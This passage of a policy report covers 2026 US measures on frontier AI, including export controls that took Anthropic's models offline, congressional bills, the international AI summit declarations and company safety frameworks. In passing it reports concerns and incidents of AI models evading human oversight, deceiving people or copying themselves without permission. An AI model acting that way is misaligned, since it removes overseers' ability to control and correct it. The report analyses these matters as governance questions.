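The order commits named officials to act by 1 August but requires nothing of developers. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be "covered" on that basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relied on existing budgets.

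The government had just disclaimed licensing, but ten days after the signing the Commerce Department took a much harder line. On Friday 12 June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners inside the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone that evening.

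The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. The department had told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it needed an export licence. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered almost all foreigners. For users inside the United States, the department also had to show that access to the model amounted to a "release" of technology, but people who use Fable receive answers and never see the model's parameters. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as release.

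The department's best reply is that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. A legal technology company sued over the ban on 23 June. A week later the department relaxed the controls, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

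By then the government had also affected a second company's plans. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. The administration cleared the broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, rests its argument mainly on these events. The think tank leans left, but writers on the right had reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post from the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

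Conner accepted that the government might have had good reason to act against Mythos, but objected that its standards were unpublished and that the administration applying them was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that this fight was the motive for the action.

Unlike an ordinary licensing system, the American arrangement had no published criteria, application or right of appeal. The administration could also reply that the order's disclaimer covers only the section on testing, not export law. Just Security, a legal site, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight is unlikely to wait for a court. Two episodes are weak evidence of a settled system, though in the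 second, a request was enough to change a launch.

Officials appear to have finished the framework around the 1 August deadline, but outsiders cannot check what they agreed. The officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August and did not plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In an October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

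The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of AI companies agreed on safety standards that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no dates until early December, when the six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December commitment by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit had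 not begun.

### Bills still before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws to replace these arrangements, and none has passed. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three leading proposals on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they would go before that point:

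- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent testers but has no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and have them test models before internal use as well as release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

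The SAFE draft is also the only one aimed directly at AI that speeds up its own development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that in practice it could ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, a long delay for a law meant to address the pace of AI development.

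Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

None of the three December proposals would cancel stronger state laws, but a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). If Congress had passed that draft as written, it could have suspended much of what California, New York and Illinois now require, in exchange for the federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the override.

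AI companies are also trying to influence the result. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim argued that the bill might even make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

### Britain's promised bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative programme, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

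Ministers first expected to act within months. They then delayed, partly to avoid diverging from the new American administration, and in 2025 they talked of a broader bill in a later session that would also cover copyright. By the end of that year they had published neither a bill nor a consultation on one. Under the six questions, the promise had an actor and a rough action, but no date. It also lost its most useful feature, the focus on a few frontier developers, when ministers broadened its scope. The British institute that tests frontier models has had to rely on developers' consent.

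### Whether safety rules would slow adoption

Many officials think a strategy should avoid new rules because companies that expect them will build and use less AI. Trump's June order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to CGTN (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and blamed state legislatures for some of the obstacles. The British action plan also treated light regulation as an advantage over other countries. Rules written early can target the wrong danger, and a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a start-up.

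The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects instead that if the White House must approve a model before its developer can earn money from it, officials can demand concessions, and later demands may concern what the model is allowed to say. The institute compared this with the Chinese government's veto over AI products. Conner also fears political abuse but draws the opposite conclusion, that Congress should put the powers into law and add disclosure and judicial review.

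Supporters of binding rules don't trust companies to set their own limits. In September 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories, who ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote that the June order had the parts of a workable system but didn't make them mandatory.

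The case for governments staying silent on safety is strongest where rules would apply to ordinary users of AI. The EU's high-risk duties fall partly on employers and banks that use AI to judge people, and the Commission's own proposal to delay them suggests that they are burdensome. The case for silence is much weaker where rules would apply to frontier developers. California's main duties apply only to large developers, so a hospital that buys an AI tool has nothing to file. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that rules for frontier developers should make them publish and follow safety frameworks.

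The lack of published safety rules also hinders adoption. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that created major uncertainty for the industry. A business that had built its software on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday night and could not have foreseen this from any published rule. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn under the EU's act, but the developer knows in advance what it must do to avoid that and can challenge the decision in court.

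## What the summit declarations say, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain convened the first AI summit because of the severe risks that are covered only briefly in national strategies. Its aim was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Governments have endorsed a declaration at each of the four summits so far, and ministers added a second text in Seoul.

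| Text | Endorsers | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Understand the risks of frontier AI and cooperate on them |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Turn those three priorities into "actionable items" |
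| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, with a few later additions | Advance the public interest and narrow digital divides |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for agriculture | Share the benefits of AI with all of humanity |

### Bletchley Park

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains the starkest warning of the summit declarations. The signatories, who included the United States, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They thought this harm could come from people misusing models, or from models behaving in ways their makers didn't intend or couldn't control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology,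 and thought frontier AI could also make disinformation worse.

They promised to:

- work together, through existing international bodies, towards AI that is safe, trustworthy and "human-centric";
- "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, bring in more countries, and act "as appropriate";
- build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and policies based on those risks in their own countries;
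- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep up a global dialogue and continue safety research.

The Bletchley signatories also looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which was the only item with a date, and they did meet. The other commitments are hard to break, because a government can always say that it is cooperating and that further action is not yet appropriate. The signatories said frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they only encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

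On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China issued a separate statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies.

### Seoul

The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the main text at the next summit, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). Safety was now one of three "interrelated goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity, and the leaders didn't repeat the warning about catastrophe. They promised to support AI safety institutes, build networks between them, and help put into practice the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers. They also aimed to strengthen cooperation through the UN and other bodies. The declaration's firmest wording is a promise that they "will actively include" a wide range of people in conversations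 about AI governance.

In an annex, the leaders said they intended to coordinate research on AI safety, promote common standards and develop a network of institutes. The steps "may include" sharing information about models and monitoring incidents, so a government could do neither without contradicting the text.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day and issued the most detailed account of severe risk in any of the summit declarations. They wrote that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China endorsed neither Seoul text.

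The ministers' promises cover all three goals:

- **Safety:** share good practice and test data "as appropriate", write testing guidelines together, make the work of different institutes compatible, support further scientific reports, and work with companies and researchers on risk thresholds before the Paris summit.
- **Innovation:** make AI resources easier to get for small firms, universities and researchers, and support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance.
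- **Inclusivity:** promote AI education, linguistic diversity and the participation of developing countries, and support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease.

The ministers also recognised "our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models and a growing role in promoting outside evaluations. Recognising a role does not commit a government to act on it. The work on thresholds was the only new task with a deadline.

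### Paris

France's AI Action Summit was much larger than Britain's. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people representing about 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The number of signatories also rose. The Canadian government released a list on 12 February, published on Newswire.ca as *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive*, with 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, an events organisation, later counted 61 countries and the same two bodies.

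The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which Digital Watch reproduces in full, sets out its signatories' six priorities. They wanted to make AI accessible; make it open, ethical and safe; encourage innovation without a few companies dominating the market; make AI good for workers; make it sustainable; and improve international coordination.

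They did not mention catastrophes, weapons or loss of control. In a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", they praised the work of the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to "keep addressing" were those to "information integrity", such as deepfakes and other falsehoods.

On other subjects, the Paris statement has more to check than the Bletchley Declaration:

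- Nine countries, among them France, Germany, India and Kenya, had launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. It would support shared data, computing, training and technical help.
- The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency was to run. The agency's head told the summit that it would open on 10 April, as Climate Action reported.
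- They recognised a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs.
- They reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both under the UN, and to avoid duplicating other bodies' work.
- They promised to continue work on AI transparency.

The global dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Paris summit deserves only part of the credit for it, because governments had already agreed to the dialogue at the UN in September 2024.

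### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. A government spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the statement but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States. Britain did sign summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

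Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

The American government never set out its reasons, the Law Gazette noted, but CSIS reported that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris fits that account. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and wanted growth to come before safety.

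If both accounts are right, Britain thought the statement was too weak on governance and security, while the United States thought it contained too much international governance. A comment in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* offers a simpler explanation for the British decision, which is that Britain was aligning itself with the United States and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's.

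Britain's next move fits the Oxford explanation better. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which mentions neither national security nor global governance. If the Paris statement said too little about those subjects, Britain should have found the New Delhi text unacceptable too. The obvious difference is that the United States also endorsed the New Delhi text. British concern about security was probably also sincere, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. By 2026, Britain may also have decided that a text with so little in it was not worth a second public refusal.

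### The seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration

India organised its summit around seven pillars, which it called chakras. Each has at least one initiative attached (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

| Pillar | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Help countries copy successful uses of AI |
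| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Collect technical tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pool research capacity across regions |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform | Exchange knowledge about getting AI to more people |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | Prepare workers for an economy with more AI |
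| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; a playbook on AI infrastructure | Make AI systems use less energy and fewer resources |

The governments "take note" of most of these initiatives and "recognize" the rest, but they do not promise to join, fund or use any of them. In diplomatic language, a government can take note of something without supporting it. The declaration is about three pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It provides no budget, deadline or secretariat for any of the initiatives.

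The governments promise to act themselves in only two sentences of the declaration. In the first, they say they will "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". In the second, they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to turning these into "concrete actions" for the summit's three "Sutras", or guiding themes, but don't name the themes. These sentences answer at best the first of the six questions for testing a promise, and only with "all of us".

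The leaders at the summits had little to do with the declarations' wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that member states received on 10 February, matches the final New Delhi text almost word for word. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated three days before the Paris summit opened, also contains the text "to be adopted". Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the New Delhi declaration came out a day late. Since the text had barely changed, the organisers probably used the extra time to collect signatories.

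Endorsements kept arriving after that, so reports of the total differ. On 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsers (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives 91. The longest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, has 92 numbered entries for 90 countries, the EU and IFAD.

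That list includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. A text that all six governments could accept was unlikely to require much of any of them. Two Bletchley signatories, Nigeria and Türkiye, are missing from the list, as is South Africa, which had signed in Paris.

### Why the United States and China both endorsed it

Neither government appears to have published a reason. The American endorsement is more surprising, because Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reported his statement on the day the declaration came out.

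The simplest explanation is that the declaration contained nothing for the Americans to reject. It creates no body or rules, and its reference to national sovereignty suited the American delegation, which had made sovereignty one of its themes. It also omits most of what had reportedly annoyed Washington in Paris, including the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable" and any mention of the UN and its dialogue. It still mentions energy, but as a matter of efficient engineering. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts the endorsement with the Trump administration's broad criticism of multilateral organisations and its withdrawal from several of them.

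The United States also had a commercial interest in the declaration. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the visit as a way to supply allies with American technology, and a declaration about helping every country get access to AI was useful publicity for that.

China's decision is easier to explain. It had endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries was already a main theme in Paris. The New Delhi text added no obligation that might have deterred Beijing. However, China doesn't seem to have put much effort into the event. TIME reported that it was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the same week as Chinese New Year.

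Neither endorsement is evidence that the two governments agree on AI policy. In Paris, Vance warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. A year later, the same administration endorsed a text alongside China, Russia and Iran, presumably because it didn't think that doing so created obligations to any other government.

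### How the wording on safety changed

Excluding titles, the word "safety" appears 12 times in the Bletchley Declaration, eight times in the Seoul Declaration, four times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The New Delhi text also doesn't contain "risk" or "harm". Word counts are a crude measure, but the content of the passages also moved away from safety.

| Subject | Bletchley Park | Seoul, both texts | Paris | New Delhi |
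|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe risks" | Risks to "information integrity" | None |
| Weapons and hacking | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons | None | None |
| Loss of human control | "Unintended issues of control" | Deception, evading oversight, self-copying | None | None |
| Developers | "Particularly strong responsibility" | "Particular responsibility" | Earlier voluntary commitments "noted" | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
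| Testing | Tools for safety testing | Outside evaluations; shared guidelines | None | Shared tools and benchmarks |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| AI's own energy use | None | Encourages efficient models and data centres | An observatory | A pillar, with principles and a playbook |

The Paris declaration dropped any mention of severe risk, and the New Delhi declaration a year later dropped the remaining references to safety and human rights. The declarations from all four summits use the word "trustworthy" and express general support for international cooperation and for helping poorer countries use AI. Later declarations mainly added energy, jobs and, in New Delhi, science.

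The governments at New Delhi kept a pillar on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and wrote that it was still important to understand "potential security aspects" better. "Security" could cover weapons and cyberattacks, but it usually means protecting a system from attackers. A reader who had not seen the earlier declarations would have no reason to think of a model that escapes human control.

### Whether the series abandoned safety

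The American government has described the change as deliberate. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had used the Paris summit to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Critics objected to the change. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign in Paris, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS.

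The New Delhi text drew similar criticism. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found "gaping silences" in it, and Dawn reported complaints that it was too generic to protect the public. According to TIME, the Paris and New Delhi summits were as much trade fairs for their host countries as diplomacy.

The hosts answer that a global summit has to address what most countries want from AI. Few countries have a company that builds frontier models, so most have little to gain from a meeting about how to test them, but may well need computing power, trained staff and tools that work in their own languages. The Paris signatories wrote of the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" between countries. India presented its summit as the first in the Global South, and Deccan Chronicle reported that Vaishnaw described its declaration as a shared vision based on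 the "welfare of all".

The earlier summits offer some support for this. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries endorsed a general warning, but only ten joined the statement on testing, which may well be because it was more detailed.

The need for a wider agenda explains what the hosts added, but not what they took out. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the passage on catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park and the more alarming ministers' statement in Seoul. Poorer countries were evidently willing to sign texts about severe risk alongside ones about education and access. The Bletchley Declaration also has a passage on helping developing countries build up their use of AI, so one text could cover both subjects.

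The 58 countries that signed the Paris declaration accepted a paragraph on safety, but the United States did not sign. It did sign the New Delhi declaration, which had no such paragraph. The paragraph may have been dropped more to win American support than to widen participation, although India's government has not said so, and it had its own reasons to prefer a text about growth.

The claim that the series abandoned safety is therefore right about the declarations leaders endorsed, but overstated as a description of everything around the summits. CSIS found lively discussion of severe risks at the side events in Paris, and governments and companies continued some of the work they had started at the first two summits on scientific reports, testing institutes and safety frameworks. But heads of government no longer had to say publicly that they took severe risks seriously.

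### Plans for the next summit

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. Switzerland still plans to host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028.

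The theme for Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government set two priorities in August 2026: AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". It put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of reaching these aims. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million and bars sponsors from influencing the agenda or political results.

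The second priority uses the word "safe" again, but for the use of AI rather than its development, which was the focus at Bletchley Park. Safe development is mainly the job of a few large companies, while safe use is mostly up to the hospitals, employers and public offices that buy their products. Switzerland could still put frontier developers on the agenda, since its communications office describes the priorities as deliberately open to new developments.

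When the Swiss Federal Council first offered to host the summit in June 2025, it wanted the event to highlight international law and fundamental rights. Neither is among the two priorities of August 2026. But on 6 July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told the UN dialogue on behalf of about 40 countries that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights, and said that Switzerland would use the summit to press for the participation of developing countries (La Télé). Two days later, he called international governance of AI a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

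The Swiss government wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit, and its August announcements don't mention a declaration. Groups that took part in early consultations have asked for more than another declaration. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) recommends that Switzerland build a "practical implementation layer" for international cooperation and open up how it sets the agenda and picks participants. No summit declaration so far has included an accountability mechanism, and the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where groups from five world regions discussed what mechanisms would make summit commitments meaningful.

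## Company pledges and risk thresholds agreed around the summits

The summit declarations leave most of the work of making frontier AI safe to the companies that build it, so host governments also asked those companies for voluntary pledges. The first set, from Seoul, was more specific than anything governments promised at a summit.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
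|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | At least nine, four of them Indian | Ten on the first day |
| Main promise | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Share data on how people use AI; test models in more languages | Disclose known risks; be able to shut models down |
| Outside testing | Consider results "as appropriate" | Companies choose their own methods | Support it "where appropriate" |
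| Promise to withhold a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists four more companies that had joined by 7 February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

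Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it had chosen them and give examples. It also had to describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

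This pledge answers more of the six questions than any summit declaration does. It has named actors, a document that outsiders can read, a deadline, and a requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The companies also chose their own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and could change their approach later if they publicly gave their reasons.

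Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed domestic commitments with similar language on transparency and testing for severe threats, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### The thresholds governments said they would define

The ministers who met in Seoul a day after the companies signed also promised to work out at what point a model's risks become severe and which capabilities could cause them. In their statement, as published by the Australian government, they express an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

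British officials described the agreement in firmer terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

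Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration contains such a threshold. Officials may have drafted proposals before Paris, but leaders adopted none in either text. In November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul, the governments that signed the Paris Call were still promising to establish a "common framework" for evaluating frontier models.

### Who published a safety framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, the list included ten of the original 16 signatories.

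The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the same 16 companies on whether they had fulfilled every part of the pledge and found that ten had not. Six got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The six Fs probably went to the companies missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. That would leave four companies, including Meta and xAI, that had published something but had not fulfilled the whole pledge.

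Later counts cover all 20 signatories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found 12 with a published framework and named six without one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight without one, including all three Chinese signatories. The difference is probably IBM and Samsung, which Stelling and colleagues list in neither group. On the higher count, two in five signatories had not published a framework, which was the easiest of their commitments to meet.

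### How specific the thresholds are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0 to 100%, and two more checked them for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

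| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a young industry could not be expected to match nuclear power. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, which is a more useful comparison. Most companies could therefore have promised far more without devising any new provisions. G42's third-place result deserves some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework.

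The thresholds were among the weakest parts. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the capabilities that would trigger action. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (real help to someone building a weapon) without specifying how much help counts. OpenAI was an exception in that it set a number for AI that improves itself. One of its triggers is that a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to trick a model into giving a dangerous answer.

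Even the companies that put numbers on harm chose very different ones. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither company stated how likely such a disaster would have to be before it held back a model. Shared government thresholds could have settled at least how much harm is too much.

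Companies also scored poorly on the promise to halt development when safeguards fall short. Only Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored at least 50% for having a clear policy on this, and xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The other eight scored 25% or less, although all 12 had signed the Seoul text.

These scores measure companies' written policies rather than their practices, so a company with careful engineers and a policy with little detail would score badly. But the Seoul pledge itself required thresholds that outsiders could check, so vague thresholds fall short of the companies' own promise as well as SaferAI's benchmark.

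*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether staff followed the procedures, so they do not cover whether the procedures work.

### Frameworks that companies later weakened

Stelling and colleagues could compare old and new versions for two companies. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. The final version dropped the draft's commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards and changed a promise to immediately notify law enforcement to "we may notify". It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

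Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. The second version set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The third compares the pace only with "historical rates". It also allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. Neither company explained its changes clearly, although the Seoul text required signatories to give their reasons publicly.

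Anthropic went further in February 2026, and it did explain the change. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, without waiting for other companies to do the same. SaferAI had scored the previous version, so the highest-rated framework in the study has since lost one of its most important provisions.

The previous version already said that if a competitor built a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would also press the American government to regulate. Anthropic published its reasoning in 2026, which met the Seoul condition for changing its approach. The change is much harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, because that promise contains no exception for a company whose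 rivals do so.

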